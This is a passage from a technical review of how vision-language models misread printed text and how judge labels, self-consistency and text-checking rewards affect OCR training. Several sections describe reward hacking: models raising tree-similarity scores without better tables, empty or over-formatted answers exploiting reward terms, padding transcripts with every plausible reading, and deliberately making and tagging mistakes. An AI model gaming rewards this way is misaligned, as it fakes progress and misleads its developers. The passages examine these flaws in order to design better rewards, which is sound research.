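The researchers also tested the theory on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 900 charts. They found 97 answers that were wrong even though at least three-quarters of the redrawings agreed. Multiplying the values exposed 57 of the 64 errors on which they tried it, and adding a constant exposed 48 of 64. Swapping labels exposed only 2 of 31.

In 28 of the 97 cases, no edit exposed the error. These misreadings may commute with all the edits, as the theory suggests, but there are other possible explanations. Each chart had at most three edits, and one of them only changed the range of the axis, which the theory predicts will expose nothing. The test also allowed numerical answers to be off by 5%. However, changing the axis range did expose 13 of the 97 errors, so the model's misreadings weren't perfectly systematic.

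A 5% tolerance suits values that a model estimates from a chart, but not printed text. Reading 28.88 as 28.86 is an error of only 0.07%, so it would pass. Even an exact comparison catches this error only if the edit changes the misread digit. Suppose a model always misreads a final 8 as a 6. Raising the price by $10 gives 38.88, which the model reads as 38.86. That is exactly $10 more than its first reading, so the test misses the error. If the price goes up by $1.01 instead, the model correctly reads 29.89, which doesn't match the 29.87 calculated from its first reading.

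These edits also require the data behind the image. A developer who has the data usually knows the correct answer already and could compare it with the model's answer directly. For real charts, Khanbayov and Kurban had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the data and drew new charts from it. But if small or damaged print in the original caused the model's error, the model may not repeat it on a clean new chart.

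Changing the image without changing the correct answer can still help if it removes the cause of the error. When Cheng and colleagues cropped their images to the marked word, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 89.9%. Comparing its readings of the full image and the crop would therefore have exposed many of its errors. Some crops also enlarged the word, so not all of the improvement came from removing the scene.

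### Locating doubtful text

A model's token probabilities can point to doubtful places within a single transcript. Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, had GPT-4o transcribe scanned pages of mathematical research and calculated the entropy at each token:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy is 1 bit if the model gives "8" and "6" a probability of 50% each, and 0.08 bits if it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%. The service returns the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, so Kaltchenko treats all the others as a single token, which can underestimate the entropy but never overestimate it.

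Kaltchenko then averages the entropy over a sliding window, typically ten tokens long, and highlights the windows with the highest values. On a small set of pages at three resolutions, these windows contained the vast majority of GPT-4o's errors. Averaging is better at catching garbled formulas, which affect several tokens in a row, than single misread digits. One digit with an entropy of 1 bit among nine certain tokens raises the window's average to only 0.1 bits.

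Another approach is to train the model itself to mark doubtful text. *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* uses GRPO to train a model to transcribe damaged documents and put tags around the passages most likely to be wrong.

Token probabilities are less useful when a model is consistently wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban compared methods on 97 chart errors that remained after the charts were redrawn. At settings where each method also flagged 14% of correct answers, token probabilities flagged 25.8% of the errors and editing the data flagged 53.6%.

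## Training on labels made by other models: what happens to text reading

Many developers train vision-language models on a judge model's opinions, or on the consistency of the trained model's own answers, without separately checking whether it read the text correctly. Scores on text-reading tests usually rise a little after such training. But none of the experiments below counts misread text separately, and a model can gain a point or two while the misreadings it shares with its judge become more common.

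### RLAIF-V, step by step

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Open models were poor at grading whole answers, so the researchers had the judge check one fact at a time.

Suppose a student has to describe a receipt with a printed total of 28.88. The method works like this:

1. The student answers the same prompt several times. Only the random seed changes, so the answers have a similar style and differ mainly in content. One says that the total is 28.86 and another says 28.88.
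2. A small language model splits each answer into single factual claims, leaving out opinions. One claim is "the total is 28.86".
3. The claim becomes a yes-or-no question: "Is the total 28.86?"
4. The judge looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no". If "no" is more likely, the claim counts as rejected.
5. Each answer loses one point per rejected claim. When two answers have different scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer in a training pair. The method keeps at most two pairs per prompt.
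6. The student trains on the pairs with DPO, and the process starts again with the updated student.

Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 instructions each. Some of the instructions came from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

A shared misreading enters at step 4. If the two answers are otherwise identical, the judge's replies decide the pair:

| Judge's reading of the total | "Is it 28.86?" | "Is it 28.88?" | Preferred answer |
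|---|---|---|---|
| 28.88 | no | yes | 28.88 |
| 28.86 | yes | no | 28.86 |
| Something else, such as 28.80 | no | no | no pair |
| Too unclear, so it accepts both | yes | yes | no pair |

In the last two rows, a difference elsewhere in the answers could still create a pair, and the preferred answer might then contain 28.86 by accident. As with GRPO, the method can't correct the misreading if every answer contains it.

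Like re-reading, checking claims one by one ensures that the judge checks the total and that any error it notices lowers the score. But the judge never has to write down what it reads in the image, and the question primes it with the wrong number. The method also ignores the judge's confidence, so a 51% "yes" counts as much as a 99% "yes".

People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 66.7% when the judge scored whole answers. But agreeing only meant finding the preferred answer at least as good as the other, so a pair in which both answers misread the total could count as agreement. Yu and colleagues don't break the figure down by type of error.

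### Objects improved more than text

The method reduced object hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the image. After training with the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B as its judge, LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated objects in 10.5% of its image descriptions, down from 54.5%. The rate for OmniLMM 12B, which served as its own judge, fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

Yu and colleagues also built a broader benchmark with 360 questions, 39 of them about reading text. It compares each answer with GPT-4V's for trustworthiness, on a scale where GPT-4V itself gets 50. They report two subsets separately, and pooling them gives:

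| Student | Judge | All 360 questions | 39 text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 36.8 → 45.2 | 28.6 → 34.3 |
| OmniLMM 12B | itself | 45.2 → 55.7 | 31.8 → 32.0 |

The student that judged itself improved by more than ten points overall but hardly at all on text. We would expect this if it approved its own misreadings, but the evidence is weak because a single text question is worth 2.6 points and the two students are different models. The text category also includes formulas, and an answer can lose for reasons other than a misreading.

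### Other preference data

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*. They trained the same student, Qwen2-VL-7B, on six sets of preference data with the same DPO settings. OCRBench tests text reading, and POPE tests whether a model correctly identifies which objects are present.

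| Preference data | Source of the preference | OCRBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| RLHF-V | human corrections | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| RLAIF-V | open model checking claims | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V's ratings | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| Topic-Overwrite | automatic rewriting of faulty passages | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| MMPR | mainly matching against known answers | 86.3 | 86.4 |
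| IPA | Qwen2-VL-7B with a reference answer | 87.3 | 87.2 |

OCRBench has 1,000 questions, so the gain from RLAIF-V is a net two questions, and the gain from human corrections is one. These differences are too small to show which source of feedback is better for reading text. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, since the datasets differ in their images, questions and answers.

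Of the sets without reference answers, VLFeedback improved text reading the most, but it made object recognition worse. Results on objects therefore can't be used in place of results on text. RLAIF-V's large improvement on objects also didn't carry over to this stronger student.

IPA, the researchers' own method, did best on both tests. Its 89,000 pairs come partly from questions about documents, charts and signs, and its judge is given a reference answer. Either could explain the gain. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same pairs raised its OCRBench score from 87.5 to 88.2 and its POPE score from 86.2 to 86.6.

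Better evidence that a trained judge can recognize correct text comes from using the judge to choose answers rather than to train a student. In *MR. Judge* (2025), Pi, Bai and colleagues trained a judge on planted errors, including misread text. The judge then picked the best of four answers to each question in MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images. For answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they had built the judge from, this raised the text-reading score from 68.5 to 72.6 and the object-recognition score from 62.1 to 65.0.

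So a judge from the same family can be useful for text on average. It could still share misreadings with the model it judges, and prefer the wrong string on a few questions while picking well on most. Many of the text questions also require other skills, such as arithmetic.

### Labels from the student's own answers

Some methods do without a separate judge. In *EvoLMM* (2025), Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues have one copy of a model write questions about unlabeled images and another answer each question several times. Apart from a penalty for long answers, the reward for an answer is

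reward = (share of answers that agree with it)^γ

where γ is between 0 and 1. If four of five answers say 28.86 and one says 28.88, then with γ = 1 each wrong answer gets 0.8 and the correct one gets 0.2. Nothing outside the model can reverse this. The copy that writes the questions also earns the most when the answers are moderately divided, which steers training toward doubtful cases such as a blurred digit.

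Other methods use the most common answer as the label. *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* (2025) explains why this can work. If *n* independent answers to a two-way question are each right with probability *p*, then for odd *n*

P(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for all *k* > *n*/2

If five independent answers each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the second case in text-only reasoning, where training settles on popular wrong answers.

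*RISE* (2026) adds two filters. It takes the most common of ten answers, keeps it only if 30% to 80% of the answers agree, and then asks the same model whether that answer is correct. A misreading that appears in seven of ten answers passes the first filter, and a model that consistently misreads the text will probably approve it at the second. The first filter discards a misreading that appears in all ten, so training neither reinforces nor corrects it.

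In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such labels are wrong. People checked labels for 500 generated questions about photos, charts, diagrams and infographics. About 24% of the majority-vote labels were wrong, as were 18% of those that a model judge had approved. These figures include every kind of error, not just misread text.

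Their own method, VQS, has the model turn each image into a structured record, such as a table of a chart's values. A fixed program then writes a question and calculates the answer from the record, and the model confirms each fact the program used. This reduced the share of wrong labels to about 6%. The program introduces no misreadings, but if the record contains the wrong value 28.86 and the model confirms it, the calculated answer will also be wrong.

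### What happened to the scores

Text scores mostly improved. The table includes *Vision-Zero* (2025), in which Wang, Liu and colleagues had copies of a model play a game about images. One player sees a blank image, and the others try to identify that player from everyone's clues. The game rewards correct identification and clues that attract little suspicion, so a misread number may carry no penalty if the other players misread it too.

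| Method | Student | Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60 steps of 256 images | ChartQA | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| RISE | Qwen3-VL-8B | 60 steps of 256 images | ChartQA | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Vision-Zero | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,000 charts | ChartQA | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| Vision-Zero | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,000 charts | TextVQA | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Vision-Zero | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,000 charts | DocVQA | 94.8 | 95.9 |
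| Vision-Zero | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,000 charts | OCRBench | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| VQS | Qwen3-VL-8B | 96 steps of 256 questions | InfoVQA | 81.2 | 83.1 |

The questions in ChartQA are about charts, and those in InfoVQA are about infographics. RISE also lists ChartQA gains of 2.7 points for EvoLMM and 2.0 for VisPlay, a majority-vote method, both with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts at 79.5 on ChartQA in one paper and 86.1 in another, a difference larger than any of the gains, so only changes within a study are comparable. The choice of images also matters. When *Vision-Zero* used pictures of simple shapes instead of charts, scores on TextVQA and OCRBench each fell by 0.2 points.

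Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to bad labels. The same paper reports scores for MM-Eureka, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems with known answers. It scored 81.1 on DocVQA, down from 94.8, and 77.3 on ChartQA, down from 86.1. A drop in text reading after training on AI feedback therefore wouldn't prove that the judge had misread anything.

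Neither *RISE* nor Heakl and colleagues used a test dedicated to object hallucination. The closest comparison is Heakl and colleagues' audit of the model that confirms facts in VQS, in which four other models checked the same claims. Among claims the original checker had accepted, at least two of the four models rejected 8.3% of those about chart values, 26.7% of those about arrows in diagrams, and none of those saying an object was present.

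The checker caught 244 of 247 planted errors, so it wasn't approving everything. It has the same weights as the model that wrote the record, so both may have misread some of the disputed chart values in the same way. But the other models could also be wrong, and the researchers treat these figures as warning signs rather than error rates.

### Why a higher score can hide shared misreadings

A wrong label lowers a test score very little if the student was already giving that answer. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and on 40 of them the student and judge tend to misread the text in the same way. Before training, the student gets 10 of those 40 right, along with 850 of the other 960, for a score of 86.0%. After training on the judge's labels, it gives the shared wrong answer on all 40, but its score rises to 87.0% because it now gets 870 of the other 960 right.

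An experiment in *RISE* shows that a benchmark score can reveal little about the quality of the labels. When the researchers removed the model's check on questions and answers, the share of generated questions that were valid and had correct labels eventually fell below 10%. After 60 steps, the student's average over seven benchmarks had dropped from 48.2 to 44.9, but its ChartQA score was 80.0, slightly above its starting score of 79.5.

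Net gains also conceal answers that got worse. VQS raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-2B by 3.18 points, but it changed 7.82% of the model's benchmark answers. If both figures give every question equal weight, up to

(7.82 − 3.18) / 2 = 2.32%

of the answers could have gone from right to wrong.

A model can also score better on a chart test without reading text better. *Focus-then-Context* (2026) describes ChartQA as a test of complex reasoning and arithmetic. In VQS, scores rose by 7.4 points on questions that involve subtracting one chart value from another and by 0.4 points on questions about a single attribute of an object. The researchers also froze the vision encoder, so the student's gains must have come from better use of what the encoder already provided.

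### The missing comparison

No study appears to have trained one student on human labels and another on a judge's labels for the same text errors. Yu and colleagues made the closest comparison, but for errors about objects. Using the same instructions, they trained LLaVA 1.5 7B either on human corrections or on pairs labeled by LLaVA-NeXT, the judge. The model hallucinated objects in 28.5% of its descriptions after training on the human data and in 10.1% after training on the judge's data. However, the human data corrected answers from other models, while the judge compared answers from the student itself. Because the two sets differed in more than their labels, the result doesn't show that the judge was more accurate than people.

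A study of misread text would need to have people and the judge label the same pairs of answers. It could extend the judge test described earlier, which uses a student's own misreadings of known text and has the judge transcribe the disputed text without seeing the answers. Each pair would contain one misreading and an otherwise identical answer with the correct text.

One copy of the student would then train on the human labels and another on the judge's. Tests on new images would need to count errors separately for text the judge reads correctly, text it misreads differently from the student, and text where it makes the student's original mistake. If the judge-trained copy did worse mainly in the last group, shared misreadings would be the likely cause. If it did equally badly where the judge reads the text correctly, the more likely cause would be that the judge doesn't use what it reads.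 A third copy, trained by comparing its output directly with the known text, would show how much of the damage a text check prevents.

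## Training with rewards that check the text

Developers already train document-reading models the same way that third copy would learn, using a program to compare each transcript with known text. Without a judge, no second model can repeat the student's misreading or skip the price tag. Training can still go wrong if the reference text is wrong or missing, or if the formula gives a digit so little weight that the student hardly learns from misreading it.

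### Edit distance

The simplest reward is a similarity score that falls as the edit distance between transcript and reference grows. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, used one to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, sampling eight transcripts per page. A program divides the transcript and the reference into segments, such as paragraphs, and finds the best one-to-one match between them. It then adds three scores:

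edit score = average over matched segments of (1 − edit distance / length of the longer segment)

count score = 1 − |reference paragraphs − output paragraphs| / reference paragraphs

order score = 1 − pairs of paragraphs in the wrong order / all pairs of paragraphs

A perfect transcript gets a reward of 3. The count score keeps a model from raising its average edit score by leaving out a paragraph it reads badly, which would otherwise work because the edit score covers only matched segments.

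The calculation is cheap, and most of the cost lies in obtaining the references. Wang and colleagues assembled about 400,000 documents and trained on 43,000 of them. They also fine-tuned the same model on 43,000 documents, which means training it to reproduce the reference text token by token. This helps to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of new data. The table gives the average edit distance on OmniDocBench, where lower is better:

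| Training | English pages | Chinese pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.198 | 0.261 |
| GRPO, edit score only | 0.169 | 0.224 |
| GRPO, edit and count scores | 0.159 | 0.200 |
| GRPO, all three scores | 0.141 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with all three | 0.163 | 0.195 |

Reinforcement learning with the edit score alone did better than fine-tuning on the same amount of data, so the improvement didn't come only from the new documents. But these scores combine text, tables, formulas and reading order. When Wang and colleagues scored individual paragraphs regardless of their order, the two methods were close, and reinforcement learning did better only on whole pages. The model probably learned more about layout than about characters from the reward.

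The price tag shows why. Suppose a page has 3,531 characters, the average in Lee and colleagues' English test, divided into 20 paragraphs of similar length, and the transcript's only error is 28.86 instead of 28.88. If the price is in the middle of a paragraph, the edit score drops from 1 to 0.9997. Merging two paragraphs by mistake lowers the count score by 0.05, about 180 times as much. The misreading has a larger effect if the price has a line to itself, as in a price list, because that segment scores 0.8 and the average over 20 segments is 0.99.

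### Unit tests

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of a program at a time, and each test either passes or fails. In *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) applied this idea to transcripts when they trained olmOCR-2. A test may require that a certain phrase appears exactly, that a page footer doesn't appear, that one sentence comes before another, that a table cell with a given value has the correct neighbor, or that a formula looks the same when displayed. The main reward is the share of a page's tests that the transcript passes. Two smaller rewards encourage the model to end its output properly and to state details such as the page's language.

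People took hours to write and check such tests for olmOCR-bench, so Poznanski and colleagues automated the process for training:

1. They take a page from a real PDF and have Claude Sonnet 4 describe its layout.
2. Claude writes a similar page in HTML, the language of web pages.
3. A program displays the HTML as an image, and Claude compares it with the original and improves the HTML.
4. The final image becomes the training page, and a program derives the tests from the HTML.

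A misreading by Claude does not make the tests wrong. If Claude reads 28.88 as 28.86 while recreating a page, the new page prints 28.86, so a test for 28.86 is correct. The set has 2,186 pages and 30,381 tests, or about 14 per page. At roughly $0.12 a page, it cost about $260.

A test for 28.88 fails outright when the transcript has 28.86. Here is how the same transcript scores under both kinds of reward:

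| Reward | With 28.88 | With 28.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit score, price inside a paragraph | 1 | 0.9997 |
| Edit score, price on its own line | 1 | 0.99 |
| Unit tests, one of 14 covers the price | 1 | 0.93 |
| Unit tests, none covers the price | 1 | 1 |

GRPO complicates the comparison because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If eight transcripts of a page were identical except for the price, even a difference of 0.0003 would produce full-sized advantages, and both rewards would correct the digit equally well. But transcripts of a long page usually differ in other ways, such as line breaks and table structure. If those differences give the scores a standard deviation of 0.1, the wrong digit lowers a transcript's advantage by about 0.003 under the edit score and about 0.7 under the unit tests.

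Unit tests also have weaknesses. The case in the last row of the table is common because the program tests only a random sample of table cells. A test for the presence of 28.88 also passes if the transcript contains both 28.88 and 28.86, so a model could increase its reward by writing down every plausible reading. Rangapur and colleagues note that such tests reward a model for including the right text without penalizing it for extra text. Poznanski and colleagues' tests for table cells and reading order are harder to exploit this way because they check where the text is.

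olmOCR-2 scored 82.4 on olmOCR-bench, up from 78.5 for the version before it. Poznanski and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning documents between the two versions, but they report scores after that step alone:

| olmOCR-bench category | Old fine-tuning documents | New fine-tuning documents | After GRPO on synthetic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 78.6 | 70.8 | 83.0 |
| Tables | 72.9 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
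| Multiple columns | 77.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Long passages of tiny print | 81.2 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| Old scans | 43.9 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| All eight categories | 78.5 | 78.3 | 82.4 |

The new fine-tuning documents made no overall difference, so the gain of about four points came with the last step. Besides adding the reward, that step introduced the synthetic pages and averaged the weights of six separately trained models. No version was trained on the synthetic pages with ordinary fine-tuning, which would have shown how much the reward itself contributed.

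The reward also uses the benchmark's scoring rules, so the model may have learned the tests' conventions, such as their notation, as well as how to read. Rangapur and colleagues examined the 440 mathematics tests that their own model failed and found that in 143 of them the formula was right but its notation didn't match the test's. On tiny print, where misread characters are a more likely cause of failure, olmOCR-2 scored only 0.7 points higher than its predecessor.

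### Many partial scores

Rangapur and colleagues' model, OCRia-1 (October 2026), combines graded similarity with pass-or-fail tests. Its reward has 34 terms, of which 22 give credit and 12 are penalties for specific faults, such as unfinished tables or repeated text. The terms belong to 16 groups, each with its own weight:

reward = sum over groups of (group's share of the total weight × sum of its terms)

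A scoring term adds its weight times the score, and a penalty subtracts its weight times the size of the fault. A further factor reduces the credit for seven of the content scores if the transcript is much too long, much too short or repetitive.

The effect of a wrong digit on the reward terms depends on where it is. In running text, it mainly affects a similarity score for the whole page, and only slightly. In a chart, one term measures the share of values that appear under the right row and column headings, so misreading one of 15 values would lower that term by about 7%.

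Rangapur and colleagues found that their content term, which measures whole-page similarity, varied so little among transcripts of the same page that it rarely affected their ranking. Their safeguard against uninformative terms could make this worse, because it lowers a group's weight when its scores typically have a standard deviation below 0.05. At 0.015 or less, it removes 70% of the weight. The researchers can exempt a group whose scores are alike because the model is stuck rather than because it has mastered the task.

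More terms also mean more ways to game the reward. Before training, Rangapur and colleagues tested every term on artificial answers and found several flaws:

- Terms with nothing to compare returned a middling score, which gave an empty answer a quarter of the total.
- An empty answer also did well on reading order, because it has nothing out of order.
- An answer could score well on counts and labels with every element in the wrong place.

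Some penalties can backfire too. If a model loses points for leaving a table unfinished but not for omitting it, omitting it is safer. The benchmark's formatting tests check only whether the required bold or italic text is present, so a model could pass them by formatting every line. The researchers added a penalty for excess formatting.

Other problems appeared only during training. In one run, formatting became the largest influence on the ranking within ten steps, and table scores fell. In another, the researchers applied a remedy from earlier research, rescaling the reward terms so that each varied by the same amount. This gave the penalties as much influence as the scores they were supposed to protect. The model stopped using formatting marks, which avoided the penalty for excess, and its formatting score collapsed.

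It isn't clear how much the final reward improved OCRia-1, because Rangapur and colleagues don't report its scores from before reinforcement learning. In an earlier experiment, they fine-tuned the same base model on 30,000 of the 100,979 training pages. That version averaged 0.83 on ParseBench, a benchmark of business documents, compared with 0.87 for OCRia-1 and 0.75 for the best competing system. Fine-tuning on less than a third of the pages therefore produced most of the lead. The remaining 0.04 could come from more pages, from the reward or from averaging several trained versions. The researchers mainly credit their data. On plain text, OCRia-1 scores 0.90, the same as three competitors.

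### Checking the reference text

A reward can only be as accurate as its reference text. A program generated 18,036 of OCRia-1's fine-tuning pages from known text. A group of models wrote the reference transcripts for the other 82,943, so Rangapur and colleagues had to look for misreadings in those transcripts.

A medium-sized vision-language model first audits the transcript against the page image, using 25 rules for each table, 7 for the whole page, and a few more for non-Latin scripts. For each rule, it must quote the part of the page that shows whether the transcript passes. One rule covers characters that differ from the print, including printed typos that the transcript has corrected. Another covers invented text, such as a plausible page number in the footer. When the transcript breaks a rule, the model corrects it.

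If the page comes from a digital PDF, a further check compares the transcript with the file's text layer, the characters stored in the file. The text layer doesn't record which characters form a heading or a table cell, but it records the price as 28.88 however small the print. A page that passes both checks becomes a reference. If a page fails either check, a larger vision-language model corrects and re-evaluates the transcript. People review the page only if the larger model can't resolve the problem.

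Scanned pages have no usable text layer, so they always go to the larger model. If the transcript has 28.86 and both checking models also read the tag as 28.86, every check passes and no person sees the page. The audit therefore has the same weakness as a judge, except on digital pages, where the text layer is independent of all the models.

The references for reinforcement learning came from four sources:

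| Source of the reference | Share of 11,234 pages |
|---|---|
| Program that generated the page | 32.7% |
| PDF text layer alone | 6.4% |
| Model, anchored to the PDF text layer | 10.9% |
| Model, from the image alone | 50.0% |

For real pages, Wang and colleagues compared the outputs of several models, kept only the regions where the models agreed, and had three document experts inspect about 5% of the data. Filtering by agreement does not remove errors that the models share.

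When the reference contains the student's own misreading, a text check penalizes the correct answer, just as a judge with the same misreading would. The size of the penalty depends on how sensitive the reward is to small errors. A wrong price in the reference barely affects the edit score of a long page, but it makes a unit test for that price reject every transcript that has the right one. References must therefore be accurate to the digit when a single digit can change the reward this much.

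### Comparing pictures

Another approach avoids reference text by turning the student's output back into a picture. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, train students to convert images of charts, tables and drawings into code or markup. A program displays the result as an image, and a trained comparer, also named Visual-ERM, looks at the original and the copy. It lists the differences and rates the severity of each from 1 to 3. If *S* is the total severity,

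reward = (1 if the output can be displayed, otherwise 0) + (1 − *S* / largest *S* in the batch)

Suppose the worst output in the batch has a total severity of 20, and the comparer rates a wrong price as 2. The error then lowers the reward by 0.1, far more than it would under the edit score.

Liu and colleagues built the comparer from Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained it on about 340,000 pairs of images (104,000 of charts, 125,000 of tables and 111,000 of drawings). Some copies contain planted errors, and others contain mistakes that weaker models made on their own. GPT-5-mini listed the differences in each pair. Once the comparer was built, a training step that used it took 0.17 hours, compared with 0.15 hours for a step with a text-based reward.

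The researchers trained the same student, also Qwen3-VL-8B, on tables with three different rewards. One is tree similarity, which compares the structure and contents of two tables as text. Another uses DINO, a general-purpose image encoder, to measure how similar two pictures are. The first two results are from OmniDocBench:

| Reward | Tree similarity (higher is better) | Edit distance (lower is better) | olmOCR-bench table tests |
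|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.9 | 23.2 | 75.3 |
| DINO | 62.2 | 37.0 | 71.7 |
| Tree similarity | 79.2 | 31.6 | 78.6 |
| Visual-ERM | 81.4 | 20.7 | 78.1 |

When tree similarity was the reward, the model's score rose steadily during training, but its tree similarity on the benchmark hardly improved and its edit distance got much worse. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. In one of their examples, a table with wrong numbers and a faulty heading still had a tree similarity of 0.92.

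The last column is more relevant to misread digits because those tests check for particular values in particular cells. Tree similarity did about as well as Visual-ERM on those tests. Comparing pictures improved the tables overall, but these results don't show that it corrects wrong numbers better.

On charts, Visual-ERM raised the student's average score from 69.6 to 78.0. DINO, a much cruder comparison, raised it to 76.1, which is 6.5 of the 8.4 points. Part of the gain came from code that ran more often. When the task was to reproduce a chart exactly, the share of working programs rose from 82.2% to 92.5% with Visual-ERM. On drawings, a student that started out stronger improved from 87.9 to 91.6, but drawings contain little text. The training did not make the students noticeably better at answering questions about documents, as their DocVQA scores stayed between 95.5 and 95.8.

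A model trained to compare images can probably overlook a changed digit. Liu and colleagues tested theirs, Visual-ERM, on 1,335 pairs of images, with differences listed by several models and checked by people. The 298 table pairs contain 284 numerical errors, 884 text errors and 185 layout errors. Under strict matching, Visual-ERM's F1 score on tables was 56.4%, compared with 48.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B without special training. Special training improved detection greatly, as it did for DOCR-Inspector-7B. But if precision and recall were about equal, Visual-ERM still missed more than four in ten of the table errors, and there is no separate score for numerical errors.

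The comparer also started as the same model as the student. If both read a blurred 28.88 as 28.86, the student's copy shows a clean 28.86, and the comparer may find no difference. Seeing the two pictures side by side could help it notice that the last digits have different shapes, but nobody has measured this. The comparer's training labels may also be incomplete, because the researchers discarded differences that GPT-5-mini had reported wrongly but don't describe a way to recover the ones it had missed.

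### Rewards for leaving unreadable text out

When a digit isn't legible, no reward can teach a student to read it, but training can change whether the student guesses. Suppose a thumb covers the last digit of 28.88, and the reference text has the full price. Leaving a gap gives a similarity of 0.8. Guessing gives 0.8 if the digit is wrong and 1 if it is right. Since a guess never scores lower than a gap, training on this reward encourages guessing. *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* likewise attributes fluent but wrong text on damaged pages to training that emphasizes accuracy.

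*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reference instead, replacing each unreadable character with a space. The correct reading of the covered price is then "28.8" followed by a space. Leaving that space now scores 1, and writing any digit there scores 0.8, even if the digit is right.

Their students have to list the clear characters, list those that are partly hidden but still recognizable, and then give the final text. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a fully covered "ti". The student should report the "e" as unclear but include it in the final text, and leave spaces for "ti". The reward is a weighted sum of three edit similarities:

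reward = *c*₁ × unclear characters + *c*₂ × clear characters + *c*₃ × final text

He and colleagues tested this on KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 questions about artificially damaged cards, receipts and other documents. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
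| Their model after fine-tuning | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Their model after GRPO | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The paper describes the result as an improvement of about 28 points over GPT-4o in hallucination-free accuracy. Fine-tuning accounts for 22 of those points and reinforcement learning for about 6, though the reinforcement learning stage also added new training images. The scores are average similarities, so an answer with an invented digit still gets partial credit. GPT-4o's score of 22.8 on clear characters seems too low to be explained only by how well it reads text. It may have had trouble with the unusual task of sorting characters by legibility, which the other model had been trained to do.

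Changing the reward gives better evidence of what each part does. When He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters, the score for unclear ones was 44.2, well below the 57.3 the model reached with fine-tuning alone. Rewarding only the final text gave 54.1. The model apparently does worse on whatever the reward leaves out. The full reward didn't harm ordinary reading. On three parts of OCRBench, the model trained with it scored within two points of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

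This reward depends on who decides which characters are unreadable. For the benchmark, GPT models and Qwen2.5-VL-72B helped judge whether each damaged character was still visible. If the training labels come from such models, a student that reads better than they do would lose points for correctly reading characters they couldn't. The reward can also favor caution over reading, because leaving a space has the higher expected score whenever the student estimates that a character is more likely to be labeled unreadable than to be labeled readable and match its guess.

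*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* lets a model keep its guess and tag it as uncertain. On Blur-OCR, the paper's benchmark of damaged documents, the tags had an F1 score of 0.685. If precision and recall were equal, the model failed to tag nearly a third of the text that needed it.

A reward for tagging errors is easy to game, because a model that tagged the whole page would earn the full reward. Penalizing unnecessary tags helps, but the model could then make deliberate mistakes and tag them. The paper's reward therefore balances the accuracy of the transcript against how well the tags cover its errors, and the researchers also tested how different settings affect gaming. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) instead uses probes of a model's internal states to decide when the model should decline to answer, so the model needs no new reward.

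### Where there is nothing to compare

Text checks work best on pages that a program generated and on digital PDFs, where the text exists independently of any model's reading. Photographs of shops and streets rarely come with a transcript. People can write one, but that costs much more than $0.12 a page.

Developers can also generate images of signs and price tags with known text, as Cheng and colleagues did for testing. It's uncertain how well a student trained on clean artificial images would read real ones. The olmOCR-2 results are somewhat discouraging. After training on synthetic pages, the model scored 7 points higher on tables but only 2 points higher on old scans, and it still failed more than half of the tests on old scans.

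Visual-ERM doesn't need a transcript, but it does need output that a program can turn back into something like the original image. That includes a table in markup but not an answer to a question about a photograph.

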